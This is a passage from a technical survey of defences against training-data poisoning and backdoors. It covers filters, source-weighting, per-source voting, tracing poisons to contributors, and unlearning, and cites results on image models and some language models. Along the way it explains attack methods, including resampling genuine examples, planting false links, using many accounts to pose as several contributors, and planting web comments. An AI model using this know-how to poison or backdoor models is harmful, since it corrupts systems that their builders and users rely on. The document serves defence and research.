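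An attacker may not need to change the data. A model trained on ImageNet's original photographs learns to associate tennis balls with the class "tennis ball" so strongly that adding one to another picture can change the model's prediction. In CIFAR-10, antlers have the same effect for "deer". A filter that examines only the dataset can't distinguish a pattern an attacker added from one that was already in the photographs.

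Every filter has to assume something about poisons or clean data. Activation clustering and spectral signatures assume that poisoned and clean examples have separate features. Other defences assume that the trigger is small, or that poisons don't help the model classify clean images. An attacker who knows the assumption can try to violate it.

Khaddaj and colleagues propose an assumption that is harder to violate, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They measure strength by how much one more training example with the feature changes the model's output on other examples that have it:

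s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

where g(k) is the average output on those examples after training on k examples with the feature. A backdoor that works must have high strength at some k. If a natural feature is stronger, an attacker could use that one instead, so the defender has no reason to look for the weaker one first.

In most of their experiments, the researchers estimated these strengths by training 100,000 small models, each on a random half of the data. They then removed the 10% of images most associated with strong features. The table shows how accurately a new model classified images with the trigger in tests of the label-consistent backdoor. Without an attack, accuracy would be about 87%.

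| Pictures made harder to recognise? | Poisoned | No filter | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | Strongest-feature filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 1.5% | 76% | 83% | 85% | 84% |
| Yes | 5% | 42% | 51% | 86% | 85% |
| No | 5% | 72% | 73% | 83% | 84% |
| No | 10% | 52% | 57% | 72% | 85% |

Spectral signatures did well here in three of four cases, although they had failed against the hidden-trigger backdoor. Filters can therefore sometimes detect poisoned examples even when their labels are correct. The new filter was the most consistent of the three, but it lowered accuracy on ordinary images by two to three points. It would also remove many unpoisoned pictures of cats in hats if hats were the strongest feature.

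Defenders can accept the objection and still use filters, because a filter doesn't have to recognise every possible trigger to stop common attacks or force an attacker to use weaker poisons. But a clean result rules out only the kinds of poison the filter can detect.

### What a trusted reference set changes

With a trusted reference set, the software can compare suspect examples only with verified ones, so poisoned examples that cluster together can't make each other look normal. The assembler can also measure the false-alarm rate by running the test on images it knows to be clean.

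Koh and colleagues describe another use for the trusted set. The defender trains one model on it and another on the same set plus a single new example, and rejects the example if the two models differ too much. This is slow for large networks, and it could miss a clean-label poison, which may have little effect until it is combined with others.

The trusted set has to be clean and represent the variety of the real data. If it contains no cats in hats, the software may flag every image of a cat in a hat. According to *SAGE*, earlier work found that five defences of this type failed when less than 1% of the trusted set was poisoned, and one failed with a single poisoned image among 100. The assembler should therefore take these images from sources it controls, such as its own photographs, instead of relying on people to pick clean ones by eye.

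### Which test to run first

For the running example, a reasonable order is:

1. Run the nearest-neighbour check, using a network trained on other data and k equal to the class size. It is cheap, needs no verified examples, and removed few clean images in most tests. A team that fine-tunes a pretrained network can use De Gaspari and colleagues' filter instead.
2. Train a trial model on the merged data and compute spectral scores for each class, since the first check looks for targeted attacks and could miss a backdoor.
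3. Set the threshold for the spectral scores with the trusted set. With 1,000 verified images, the assembler can choose the score that only ten of them exceed. This gives a false-alarm rate of about 1%, though the true rate could be from 0.5% to 1.8%.
4. Plant test poisons in a copy of the dataset to measure each test's detection rate, as for human checkers.
5. Examine the flagged images closely, comparing them with independent originals where possible. If this confirms two or more poisons, use them to run the method from *SAGE* on the whole dataset.

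A test with a 5% false-alarm rate would remove about 5,000 clean images from the running example. If it also caught all 100 poisons, they would make up only 2% of the removed images. At the 0.6% rate that Peri and colleagues measured, it would remove about 600 clean images.

Losing 5,000 random images out of 100,000 would probably do little harm. When Peri and colleagues removed a random tenth of CIFAR-10, the model's accuracy was 74.5%, compared with 74.6% when their own method removed far fewer images. But filters remove unusual images, such as animals photographed at night or rare breeds, and the model may have few other examples of these to learn from. The assembler should therefore set flagged images aside for review, check which groups they come from, and record who contributed each one. Many flags from one contributor are stronger evidence of tampering than the same number spread across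 all ten.

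## Compare the sources and limit what any one can do

Filters check each example separately. If the people assembling a dataset still know who contributed each example, they can also compare whole contributors, rely less on one whose data doesn't fit with the rest, or train the model so that no single contributor can decide its answer. These methods don't work after the contributions are merged, because merging removes the record of who supplied each example.

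### One hostile source in a merged pool

Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, studied a pool in which an attacker controls a fraction α of the examples and chooses both their content and their labels. They proved that no learner can then guarantee an error rate below

α/(1 − α)

Neither more data nor more computing power helps. If one of the ten contributors is wholly hostile, α is 0.1 and the limit is 11%.

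A simplified version of the proof fits the running example. Suppose one photograph in nine shows a breed that the learner cannot already identify as a dog or a wolf. The nine honest contributors supply 90,000 images, including 10,000 of this breed, correctly labelled "dog". The hostile contributor supplies 10,000 more photographs of the same breed, all labelled "wolf". If the correct label were "wolf", the attacker would write "dog" instead, and the merged pool would look identical. The learner can only guess, and a wrong guess misclassifies one photograph in nine.

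This limit applies to models that always give the same answer to the same input. A model that tossed a coin for each photograph of the breed would be wrong about those photographs only half the time, for an overall error rate of 5.6%. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) gives an algorithm that reaches this halved limit with a reasonable number of examples, which settles a question from 1999. An ordinary model can do about as well if no single input makes up a large share of the data, as in most photograph collections.

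An attacker who sees the whole pool before choosing which tenth of it to corrupt can raise an ordinary model's error rate to 20%. A contributor can't choose from the whole pool because it controls only its own images.

The attacker in the running example changes 0.1% of the pool, and the formula gives an error rate of about 0.1% for that amount. That rate is an average over all inputs, but a targeted attack has to change the answer on only one. The proof also relies on false labels, which the assembler's checkers would correct.

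### Harm without false labels

*Multi-party Poisoning through Generalized p-Tampering* (Mahloujifar, Mahmoody and Mohammed, 2018) shows that an attacker can do some harm even with genuine, correctly labelled examples. In the paper's model, m parties take turns supplying data and the attacker controls k of them. What a controlled party sends must stay within a distance p of what it would honestly have sent, which roughly means that the attacker can replace a share p of that party's examples. The attacker can then raise the chance of an error in proportion to p·k/m.

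The attack works by resampling. Suppose the attacker wants the finished model to mistake one particular dog for a parrot. Whenever it can choose an example, it does the following:

1. It draws an ordinary example, such as a genuine photograph of a parrot.
2. It completes the training set with made-up contributions, drawn from the same kind of data that the other parties would supply.
3. It trains a model on this set and checks whether the model makes the mistake.
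4. If so, it submits the photograph. If not, it starts again with another one.

The attacker chooses which genuine photographs to send but doesn't alter them, so no single photograph contains anything for a checker or filter to find.

Let μ be the chance that the model makes the mistake without an attack, given the luck of which examples the parties happen to supply. With the attack, the chance is at least about

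μ^(1 − p·k/m)

The table works this out for one controlled party among ten.

| Chance of the mistake without an attack | All of the party's examples chosen (p = 1) | 1% of them chosen (p = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 53.6% | 50.03% |
| 20% | 23.5% | 20.03% |
| 1% | 1.6% | 1.005% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% |

These are averages over which party the attacker controls, so some contributors could achieve more and others less. The last row shows one of the proof's assumptions, that honest data must sometimes lead to the mistake. The attacker must also choose its parties at the start, see what everyone has submitted so far, and be able to draw data like theirs.

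The attack also requires a lot of computation. If μ is 20%, the attacker needs about five training runs to choose one photograph, or roughly 50,000 runs for a full share of 10,000. Attackers have better options, because in the experiments described earlier, attacks that altered pixels did far more harm with a small share of the data than you would expect from the right-hand column. The theorem matters because it shows that even a perfect check of every example would leave a contributor some influence, and that this influence grows with the contributor's share.

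### A dishonest party in practice

Hayes and Ohrimenko (2019), in *Contamination Attacks and Mitigation in Multi-Party Machine Learning*, measured what one party can do when ten pool their records. Their example is banks that train a shared model to judge mortgage applications. A dishonest bank adds records that link some group of customers with rejection. The other banks then use the model to reject these customers, and the dishonest bank gains their business.

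The researchers divided each of three datasets among ten parties and let one of them plant a false link. Unlike the attacker in the running example, this party could change labels. The table shows how often the model gave the planted answer on records with the chosen feature when 5% of all training records, half of one party's share, were contaminated.

| Data | Planted link | Without contamination | With 5% contaminated |
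|---|---|---|---|
| Census records | One racial group and low education | 0% | 22% |
| Credit card records | Single men and missed payments | 11% | 23% |
| Newsgroup posts | The word "Computer" and baseball | 0% | 37% |
| Newsgroup posts | The word "BMW" and baseball | 0% | 38% |

The shared model was still more accurate overall than a model trained on one party's data, so an honest party would have had good reason to use it.

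Simple comparisons between the parties often missed the contamination. Hayes and Ohrimenko trained a model on nine parties' records and tested it on the tenth's, expecting it to do badly on the dishonest party's records. When contaminated records made up 1% to 8% of the training set, the difference was negligible. A statistical test of whether two parties' records had the same mix of features did not detect the attack when the attacker changed 1% of its records. The test detected changes above 5%, but it doesn't work for text, where most words are too rare to compare.

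Their own defence trains two networks against each other. The main network does the task, and the second one looks at the main network's output and guesses which party supplied the record. The main network's weights are adjusted to minimise

task error − c · (second network's error)

where c was 3 in the experiments. The main network therefore loses points whenever its answers reveal who supplied a record. A link that occurs in only one party's data would reveal this, so the main network has a reason not to learn it. Training requires the name of the party behind each record, but nobody has to know which party is dishonest or what it has planted.

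On the census data, this reduced the planted answer to about the level seen in a model trained on one honest party's records. It still reduced the effect when seven of the ten parties were dishonest. Accuracy fell only from 71.5% to 70.9%, even when the researchers divided the census records by occupation to make the honest parties differ.

These tests did not include clean-label poisons. A poison aimed at a single dog might change almost none of the outputs that the second network receives, in which case the penalty would have little effect on it.

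### Keep the sources that agree with most of the others

*On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning* (Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues, 2020) proves that a learner can overcome the limit on merged pools if it is given the source of each example. The proof assumes that all honest sources draw from the same population and that fewer than half of the sources are hostile. The result holds even if the hostile sources replace all of their data and know everyone else's data and the learner's method.

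Their method compares two sources by their *discrepancy*:

d(S_i, S_j) = max over h of |R_i(h) − R_j(h)|

Here h is any model the learner might choose, and R_i(h) is its error rate on source i. If some model gets 12% of one source wrong and 15% of another, the discrepancy between the sources is at least 3 percentage points. If each model's error rate is about the same on both sources, it makes little difference which one the learner trains on.

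For a task with two classes, the assembler can search for the model whose error differs most between the two sources by taking equally large samples from both, swapping all the labels in one sample, and training a classifier on the combined data. If the sources agree, the swapped labels contradict the others and the classifier can't get its error much below 50%. If its lowest possible error is e, the discrepancy in that direction is 1 − 2e. The assembler then swaps the other source's labels instead and uses the larger result.

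The learner keeps a source if its discrepancy with each of at least half the other sources is below a threshold. The invented example below uses a threshold of 3 points and five sources, two of which (D and E) are hostile and have coordinated their data.

| | A | B | C | D | E | Others within 3 points | Keep? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 1 | 2 | 9 | 9 | 2 | Yes |
| B | 1 | – | 2 | 8 | 8 | 2 | Yes |
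| C | 2 | 2 | – | 10 | 9 | 2 | Yes |
| D | 9 | 8 | 10 | – | 1 | 1 | No |
| E | 9 | 8 | 9 | 1 | – | 1 | No |

D and E are close to each other, but each needs two close neighbours to pass and has only one accomplice. With ten sources, a source needs five of the other nine as close neighbours. Even if four sources are hostile, each of the six honest ones has five honest neighbours and passes. A hostile source has only three accomplices, so it must also be close to at least two honest sources. To do that, it must supply data on which every model performs almost as it does on honest data, which limits the harm.

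With five hostile sources out of ten, an honest source has only four honest neighbours and could be the one that the learner rejects.

The threshold has to allow for chance, because two honest samples never match exactly. That allowance lets the attacker in the running example pass. Altering 100 of its 10,000 images can change any model's error rate on that source by at most 1 percentage point, and chance differences between sources of this size are of the order of 1/√10,000, also 1 point. A threshold strict enough to exclude this contributor would probably exclude some honest ones too. The guarantee still holds, because it concerns the average error rate, which hardly changes when one dog is misclassified.

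The assembler can't use discrepancy to tell sources apart when the network is large enough to memorise any labels. Such a network could get everything right on one honest source and everything wrong on another, so every pair of sources would have the highest possible discrepancy. In practice, the assembler can compute features with a fixed network and compare the sources with a simple classifier on top. The guarantee then covers only that classifier, not a larger network that the assembler later trains on the surviving sources.

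### What merging gives up

Konstantinov and colleagues also proved that a learner can't get this protection after merging. Take any method that first pools the data, even one designed to resist corruption. For some tasks, a hostile fraction α of the sources can then push the error rate above

α/(8(1 − α))

with a probability of more than 5%, however much data each source supplies. For one hostile source in ten, this is 1.4%. The attacker is no stronger after merging. The learner just no longer knows which examples belong together.

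The example of the dog that might be a wolf shows why it helps to know which source each label came from. The merged pool has 10,000 "dog" labels and 10,000 "wolf" labels for these animals. Keeping the sources separate reveals that nine contributors each labeled about 1,100 of them dogs, while one contributor labeled 10,000 of them wolves.

If the learner keeps the sources separate and filters them, its error rate approaches the best possible one as each source grows. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the gap shrinks at the rate

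1/√(km) + α/√m

where k is now the number of honest sources and m the number of examples per source. The first term is what a learner would expect from all the honest data together. The other one is the price of not knowing who is honest. With m = 10,000, the terms come to the following, in percentage points:

| Situation | 1/√(km) | α/√m | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| One honest source alone | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
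| Ten sources, all honest | 0.32 | 0 | 0.32 |
| Ten sources, one hostile | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.43 |
| Ten sources, four hostile | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.81 |

Even with four hostile partners, an honest contributor does better by this measure than it would alone.

The table compares the situations, and the sums are not forecasts of the error rate. With the paper's constants and 95% confidence, the guarantee for one hostile source is more than 6 points, before adding terms for the complexity of the model. That sounds weaker than the 1.4% limit for merged data. But with a million images per source, the 6 points fall to about 0.6, while the limit for merged data does not change.

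Adding more sources doesn't make up for having too little data from each one. If a fraction α of the sources is hostile, say a tenth, and each source supplies m examples, the error can't fall below a level proportional to α/m, however many sources there are. Ten thousand volunteers with ten photographs each supply as much data as the ten contributors, but ten photographs are too few to show whether a volunteer is honest.

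### Weight each source by a trusted reference set

An assembler with a trusted reference set can compare each source with that set instead of with the other sources. Konstantinov and Lampert (2019), in *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources*, use the same discrepancy to give each source i a weight w_i. The weights add up to 1, and the method chooses them to minimise

Σ w_i · d(S_i, S_T) + λ · √(Σ w_i²/m_i)

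S_T is the trusted set and m_i is the number of examples in source i. The first term favours sources that resemble the trusted set. The square root favours spreading the weight in proportion to size, so that the model learns from as much data as possible. The number λ sets the balance between the two, and the assembler chooses it by testing several values on the trusted set.

Suppose nine of the ten contributors each have a discrepancy of 2 points from the trusted set and the tenth has a discrepancy of 10. With λ = 50, the tenth gets a weight of 5.4% and the others about 10.5% each. With λ = 20, the tenth gets no weight. If the tenth contributor is the one with 100 altered images, those images raise its discrepancy by at most 1 point, which with λ = 50 would lower its weight only from 10% to about 9.4%.

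Konstantinov and Lampert tested the method on reviews of 957 Amazon products, where the task was to tell positive reviews of one product from negative ones. The trusted set had 100 reviews of that product, and every other product supplied another 100. The error rate was 28.9% with weighting, 30.1% with the trusted reviews alone, and 31.2% with everything merged. The other products' reviews were less relevant, but nobody had tampered with any of the data, so part of the method's benefit is unrelated to attacks.

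To test weighting on corrupted data, they divided animal photographs into one trusted group of 500 images and 59 sources of the same size. They spoiled some of the sources in six ways, such as shuffling the labels, blurring the pictures or swapping the red and blue channels, and trained classifiers for 85 attributes such as "black". With 50 of the 59 sources spoiled, weighting was clearly better than merging in 468 of 510 comparisons and about equal in the other 42. Weighting did as well as training on the trusted group alone when every source was spoiled, and as well as merging when none were.

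The method doesn't need most sources to be honest, because it judges each one against the trusted set. But the corrupted sources in these tests were damaged throughout, which made them far easier to recognise than a source with a few subtle changes.

### One model per source, one vote each

Voting among models can stop an attacker without detecting the poisoned examples. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training data into separate parts, trains a model on each part, and has the models vote on every input. A poisoned example can affect only the model trained on its part, so a few poisoned examples can change only a few votes.

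Levine and Feizi assume no knowledge of the sources, so they assign each example to a part using a number computed from the example itself. With 50 models on CIFAR-10, they could guarantee that at least half of the answers would stay the same after nine images were added or removed. Altering an image counts as removing one and adding another, so the guarantee covers only four altered images. The attacker in the running example has 100 altered images, which could reach all 50 models.

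If the assembler trains one model per source instead, all 100 poisons end up in the same model, where they make up 1% of the data rather than 0.1%. That model is therefore probably easier to fool than a merged one, but it has only one of the ten votes. If the vote is 7–3, changing one vote makes it 6–4 at worst, so the answer stays the same whether the contributor has altered 100 images or all 10,000. If the vote is 6–4, one changed vote can make it 5–5, and the answer depends on the rule for ties.

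In general, one bad source can't change the answer if the winner leads by at least three votes, or by two if the winner would also win a tie. Such a lead doesn't guarantee that the answer is correct, since seven models trained on clean data can still misclassify an unusual dog.

The votes also have to be independent. Vendor B resells some of vendor A's pictures, so vendor A can influence two models and could turn a 7–3 vote into 5–5. The assembler can use the source register to move those pictures into vendor A's part before training, so that vendor A influences only one model.

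### What separate models cost

Each model learns from only part of the data, so the vote is usually less accurate than a single model trained on everything. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, measured this on all 1.28 million training images of ImageNet, reduced to 64 × 64 pixels. They made the networks narrower as the number of networks grew. They also planted a simple backdoor by spreading 32 mislabelled images, each with a black square in the middle, at random over the parts.

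| Models | Accuracy | Correct class among 100 guesses | Training time | Time to classify 50,000 images | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5% | 97.0% | 5.3 hours | 15 seconds | 70% |
| 3 | 35.9% | 92.7% | 3.7 hours | 29 seconds | 54% |
| 9 | 23.6% | 86.9% | 2.9 hours | 59 seconds | 51% |
| 16 | 18.3% | 83.2% | 2.9 hours | 119 seconds | 23% |

Training several small networks took less time than training a large one, but using them took longer. Few organisations would accept a drop in accuracy from 52.5% to 23.6%. It also matters where the poisons end up. With 128 poisons spread over 16 models, the backdoor still worked 84% of the time, compared with 95% for the single model.

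The loss of accuracy depends on how hard the task is. Telling 1,000 classes apart takes a lot of data, and with nine models each network had only about 140 images per class. In the running example, each contributor supplies about 1,000 images for each of ten classes, so the loss should be smaller. Wang and Feizi suggest testing this by training just one model on one part and checking its accuracy. If 10,000 images are enough for acceptable results, a set of 100,000 can support about ten models.

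Levine and Feizi kept accuracy high in a variant where the attacker can change only labels. All the models then share features learned from the whole set of unlabelled images, and 50 models reached 90.9% on CIFAR-10, compared with 70.2% without sharing. The attacker in the running example changes images but not labels, so the shared features could be poisoned. Features from a network trained on other data would avoid this, but that network would be another source that influences every vote.

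*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) later extended the method with training sets that overlap in a planned way, which made the guarantees somewhat stronger. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that voting is within a constant factor of the best possible defence if the conjecture in its title is true and each model learns from its data as efficiently as possible. If so, the best way to improve voting is to find models that need less data.

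### Honest sources that differ, and one attacker with many names

Real contributors draw from different populations, but the filtering theorem assumes they share one. The museum in the running example may own mostly old photographs of stuffed animals, while the volunteer app has blurred pictures of pets. A comparison could flag the museum just because its pictures are unusual, and the model would lose what may be its only pictures of some rare species. Konstantinov and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Qiao that when sources have different inputs but agree on the correct labels, a learner can find a reliable model for each source but can't reliably find one shared model for all of them.

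The assembler can reduce the problem by comparing similar data, such as only the dogs from each source or equal numbers of each class. It can also inspect a source with a high discrepancy more closely instead of dropping it. Both measures make it easier for an attacker to pass as merely unusual. Voting doesn't require the sources to look alike, but models trained on very different pictures disagree more often, so fewer answers win by a safe margin of votes.

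Counting sources is also risky if one party can appear under several names. An attacker who signs up as nine more contributors controls ten of nineteen sources, so a rule that protects the majority would protect the attacker's data and might even exclude the honest sources. New accounts on a volunteer app are easy to create. The assembler should count parties it has identified, not accounts or website addresses, and treat everything from one owner as a single source. Weighting by a trusted set doesn't depend on the number of sources in this way, but many accounts that each look normal can still add up to a large share of the weight.

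### Language models

This research has only begun for language models. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) applies voting to generated text and presents the first such guarantees for it. They cover single tokens, phrases and whole sentences, in tasks such as following instructions and choosing which software tool an agent calls. For a particular output that an attacker might want, the method computes a number of poisoned examples below which the attacker can't succeed. This is useful for agents, where the most important risk may be that an attacker makes the agent call one dangerous tool.

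*Defense via Consensus* (2026) proposes a defense against subliminal learning, in which a model picks up another model's preferences from unrelated text. A student model learns from several teachers and relies on what they agree on. The method requires knowing which teacher wrote which text, but not which teachers are reliable. It also assumes that the right answer has enough support among the teachers to win by a safe margin. If so, a preference for wolves that only one teacher has should not pass to the student, even though no one could find it by reading that teacher's lists of numbers.

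Both approaches fit fine-tuning better than pretraining. Fine-tuning data often comes from few enough vendors and models that training a separate small correction for each is practical. Pretraining sources vary much more in size. For Motif 3, training one model per source would give one model the 70% of tokens that came from Nemotron and divide the rest among all the others.

On the open web, it's unclear what should count as a source. An attacker who plants comments, as Graf and colleagues describe, could place one on each of 250 websites whose owners have done nothing wrong. Each site's data would stay almost the same. Grouping pages by website would spread the poison across many sources, like the poisons that Wang and Feizi scattered over their models. Grouping text by its author would be better, but a web archive rarely has reliable information about who wrote a comment.

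## Trace a fault to its source and repair the model

Tracing starts only after someone notices a wrong answer, and a targeted attack makes that unlikely. If the attacker in the running example gets one photograph of a dog classified as a parrot, test accuracy stays the same. A model that is right 95% of the time makes 5,000 mistakes on every 100,000 photographs, so one more attracts attention only if it hurts someone, for example when a poisoned spam filter blocks a company's emails. A backdoor gives the defender more chances to notice, because every use of the trigger produces another wrong answer.

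### Discard the examples that don't explain the error

Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Poison Forensics*, start from the suspicious input, the wrong answer, the model and all its training data. They don't need to know the type of attack. A single poison usually has little effect, so they search for groups:

1. For every training example, compute the gradient that would move the model's last layer towards having no opinion on it, with equal probability for every class.
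2. Split the examples into two clusters with similar gradients.
3. For each cluster, fine-tune a copy of the model to have no opinion on that cluster while still fitting the rest of the data.
4. If the copy is at least as confident in the wrong answer as the original model, discard the cluster as innocent.
5. Split the remaining examples again, and stop when there is no innocent cluster left to discard.

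In one attack on CIFAR-10, the original model's loss on the wrong answer was 0.61, or about 54% confidence. Forgetting an innocent cluster lowered the loss to 0.39 (68%), while forgetting the poisons raised it to 8.81 (well under 0.1%).

The table gives averages over 1,000 successful attacks of each kind. Precision is the share of flagged examples that were poisons, and recall is the share of poisons that the method flagged.

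| Attack | Training set | Precision | Recall | Minutes per trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor, wrong labels | CIFAR-10 | 99.5% | 98.9% | 11 |
| Backdoor, wrong labels | ImageNet | 99.1% | 99.1% | 143 |
| Optimised trigger, wrong labels | 2.6 million faces | 99.8% | 99.9% | 209 |
| Eyeglasses as trigger, wrong labels | 762 faces | 99.5% | 97.1% | 2 |
| Bullseye Polytope | CIFAR-10 | 98.4% | 96.8% | 19 |
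| Bullseye Polytope | ImageNet | 99.3% | 97.4% | 202 |
| Gradient matching | CIFAR-10 | 99.7% | 96.8% | 21 |
| Gradient matching | ImageNet | 99.1% | 97.9% | 194 |
| Clean-label backdoor | 600,000 software files | 99.2% | 98.2% | 58 |

If the method were similarly accurate in the running example, it would flag about 97 of the 100 altered images and one or two clean ones. The provenance records would then show that nearly all the flagged images came from one contributor. Because the method doesn't use information about who supplied each example, spreading the altered images across several contributors shouldn't hide them.

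These results are far better than those of filters that look for poisons before an attack, largely because tracing starts from a known wrong answer. When Shan and colleagues used the nearest-neighbour check to trace gradient matching on CIFAR-10, it reached 49% precision and 54% recall.

The researchers also tried to evade their own method, for example by moving the poisons' gradients closer to those of clean images. For Bullseye Polytope, this change cut the attack's success rate from 86% to 9%, while the method's precision and recall stayed above 94%.

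### Rank the contributors by influence

*Poison Forensics* needs all the training data during the trace, but a hospital may refuse to share its data or may have to delete it after training. *UTrace* (Rose, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) traces poisons in data that stays private. Several servers each hold a scrambled share of the data and compute on it together, so no server has access to the original.

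For a training example z and a wrong answer ẑ, they estimate the influence of z as

I(z, ẑ) = Σ_t η_t · cos(g_t(z), g_t(ẑ))

The sum runs over the checkpoints saved during training. At checkpoint t, g_t(z) is the gradient of the loss on z, g_t(ẑ) is the gradient for the suspicious input with the wrong answer as its label, and η_t is the step size. A gradient-matching attacker tries to maximise the cosine between these two gradients. A contributor's score is the average of its k highest influences, and the method ranks contributors by this score.

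Suppose three sources supply four images each, the model has two weights, and there is one checkpoint with a step size of 1. The gradient for the wrong answer is (3, 4). An image with the gradient (4, 3) has an influence of (4·3 + 3·4)/(5·5) = 0.96. The other influences come from the same calculation:

| Source | Influence of each image | Average of all four | Average of the top two |
|---|---|---|---|
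| A, ordinary | 0.6, 0.28, 0, −0.28 | 0.15 | 0.44 |
| B, honest but unusual | 0.8, 0.6, 0.6, 0.28 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| C, two poisons | 1, 0.96, −0.6, −0.8 | 0.14 | 0.98 |

Averaging all four images would put the blame on B, because C's clean images cancel out its poisoned ones. With k = 2, C ranks first. In experiments with a wrong-label backdoor spread over four contributors, raising k from 32 to 64 cut the detection rate from nearly 100% to under 40%.

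Rose and colleagues tested ten attacks on images, film reviews and software files, usually with ten contributors. They set a threshold for accusing a contributor that ordinary errors would exceed only 0.1% of the time. The table shows how many malicious contributors they caught on CIFAR-10.

| Malicious contributors | Backdoor, wrong labels | Gradient matching | Clean-label backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
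| 1 of 10 | 99.8% | 50% | 35% |
| 2 of 10 | 99.4% | 19% | 26% |
| 3 of 10 | 99.0% | 1% | 16% |
| 4 of 10 | 95.5% | 0% | 0.2% |

They accused at most 0.1% of the honest contributors, so the accusations were precise even where recall was poor. For gradient matching, a malicious contributor also ranked first every time, even when no score passed the threshold. An assembler could use the ranking to decide whom to investigate first. The running example would be harder because it has 100 poisons among 10,000 images, a tenth of the density in this test, where the single malicious contributor had 500 among roughly 5,000.

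An older method makes the model forget one contributor at a time and checks whether the error disappears. It caught more of the clean-label backdoors (79% with one malicious contributor), but Rose and colleagues defeated it by adding random labels to the poisons, which made the model less confident in its backdoored predictions, and by having the backdoor turn each class into a different one. On a scale where 1 means the culprit always ranked first and 0.5 means it always ranked second, the older method scored 0.32, close to the 0.29 expected from ranking ten contributors at random. *UTrace* scored 1. The forgetting step in *Poison Forensics* works similarly to the older method, so an attacker who controls labels might fool it too.

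Preparing the gradients for CIFAR-10 took 374 hours on a local network, or 1,372 hours with protection against servers that cheat. Each trace then took between 44 seconds and about four minutes, but hours over a slower connection. Most of this time goes to keeping the data secret, so an assembler who can see the data would need much less.

In *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2025) address a related setting, where contributors train on their own computers and send only model updates. They found that defences during training often do little when contributors' data differ widely or many contributors are malicious, and they propose tracing the malicious contributors in those cases.

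### Retrain without each source in turn

Influence scores are estimates. A more direct test is to retrain the model several times, leaving out one source each time, and see which removal corrects the answer. In the example above, only the model trained without source C would classify the dog correctly.

This test fails if B holds copies of C's two poisons and two are enough for the attack. Removing B leaves C's copies and removing C leaves B's, so the error remains whichever source is removed, and the test identifies none of the three. Rose and colleagues prove that this happens whenever a model can fit the clean and the poisoned data perfectly at once. The influence scores avoid this problem because B and C would both score 0.98. Retraining could also find them, but only by removing sources in combination, which means 385 combinations for ten sources of which up to four are poisoned.

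Chance can also make an honest source look guilty. If an attack succeeds in 80% of training runs, a model trained without an honest source still has a 20% chance of giving the right answer, which would wrongly implicate that source. With nine honest sources and one run for each, the chance that at least one looks guilty is 87%. Training five models without each source and requiring all five to give the right answer reduces that chance to 0.3%, but takes 50 training runs for the ten sources. An assembler who already trained one model per source for voting can instead check which model gave the wrong answer.

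Older influence functions, which estimate the effect of removing a single example, are no substitute. In Shan and colleagues' tests, their precision and recall stayed below 69% on a simple CIFAR-10 backdoor, and on ImageNet they had not finished running after 15 days on four graphics processors.

### Remove the whole source and retrain

The most reliable repair is to train again from scratch on the other nine contributors' 90,000 images. Removing only the flagged images before retraining is riskier. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* reports experiments in which 1% of the training data was bad and retraining failed to undo the harm even with 80% of the bad examples removed. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) explains that, with backdoors, the remaining poisoned examples teach the new model the trigger.

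Removing all of the contributor's images also removes the poisoned ones that nobody found. This discards 9,900 clean images, and more if the source is vendor A, because the images it sold to vendor B must be removed too.

### Fine-tuning on clean data

Retraining a large model can be too expensive, so a team may instead keep training the poisoned model on clean data. This works fairly well against general damage. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) lowered a CIFAR-10 model's accuracy to 69.6% with 1,250 poisoned images. Ten more passes over the clean images raised it to 86.7%, compared with 89.2% for retraining. The same treatment typically failed against targeted poisons, although the model's general accuracy looked fine.

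Fine-tuning on clean pictures also fails against simple backdoors. In *Subtract the Corruption*, Mozafari, Wani and colleagues (2025) briefly fine-tuned backdoored image models this way, and the trigger still worked almost every time. Clean pictures don't contain the trigger, so training on them does little to change the model's response to it.

### Does unlearning remove poison?

Unlearning methods try to remove the effect of chosen training examples from a trained model with less computation than retraining. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) distinguishes removing the influence of particular examples from removing a behaviour, since both are often called unlearning. Someone repairing a poisoned model needs to remove the behaviour, including any part caused by poisons nobody has identified.

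Pawelczyk and colleagues tested eight methods under favorable conditions, giving each the complete list of poisons and up to 10% of the original training computation. They used an image classifier with gradient-matching poisons and the language model GPT-2 with a backdoor. None of the methods matched retraining across the tests. Gradient ascent, which reverses the training steps on the poisons, weakened the targeted attack on images but not the attack on GPT-2. In the general-damage test, it reduced the classifier's accuracy to chance.

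The researchers offer two explanations, which they checked on simpler models. Poisons move the weights further than the same number of ordinary examples do, so undoing their effect takes more steps. They also move the weights in directions that clean examples hardly affect, so more training on clean data doesn't move the weights back.

A standard privacy test can miss the failure. It checks whether the model still responds to the deleted examples as if it had trained on them, and most of the methods did well on it. Pawelczyk and colleagues devised a stricter test, in which they added known random noise to some training images, and found that the finished model still reflected the noise after every method. An assembler could plant such noise before training to test a later repair.

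Later evidence is mixed. *MUBox* (2025) tested unlearning on known poisons and found that success varied greatly with attack type and settings. *Position* (2026) concludes that existing methods often fail to remove poisoned behaviour, but bases this on the experiments by Pawelczyk and colleagues.

The best results are for backdoors with a known, visible trigger. Mozafari and colleagues don't need the original training data. They put the trigger on a small set of new images, fine-tune the model on them to make the backdoor stronger, and record the change in the weights, τ. They then move the weights the other way:

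θ_repaired = θ − α · τ

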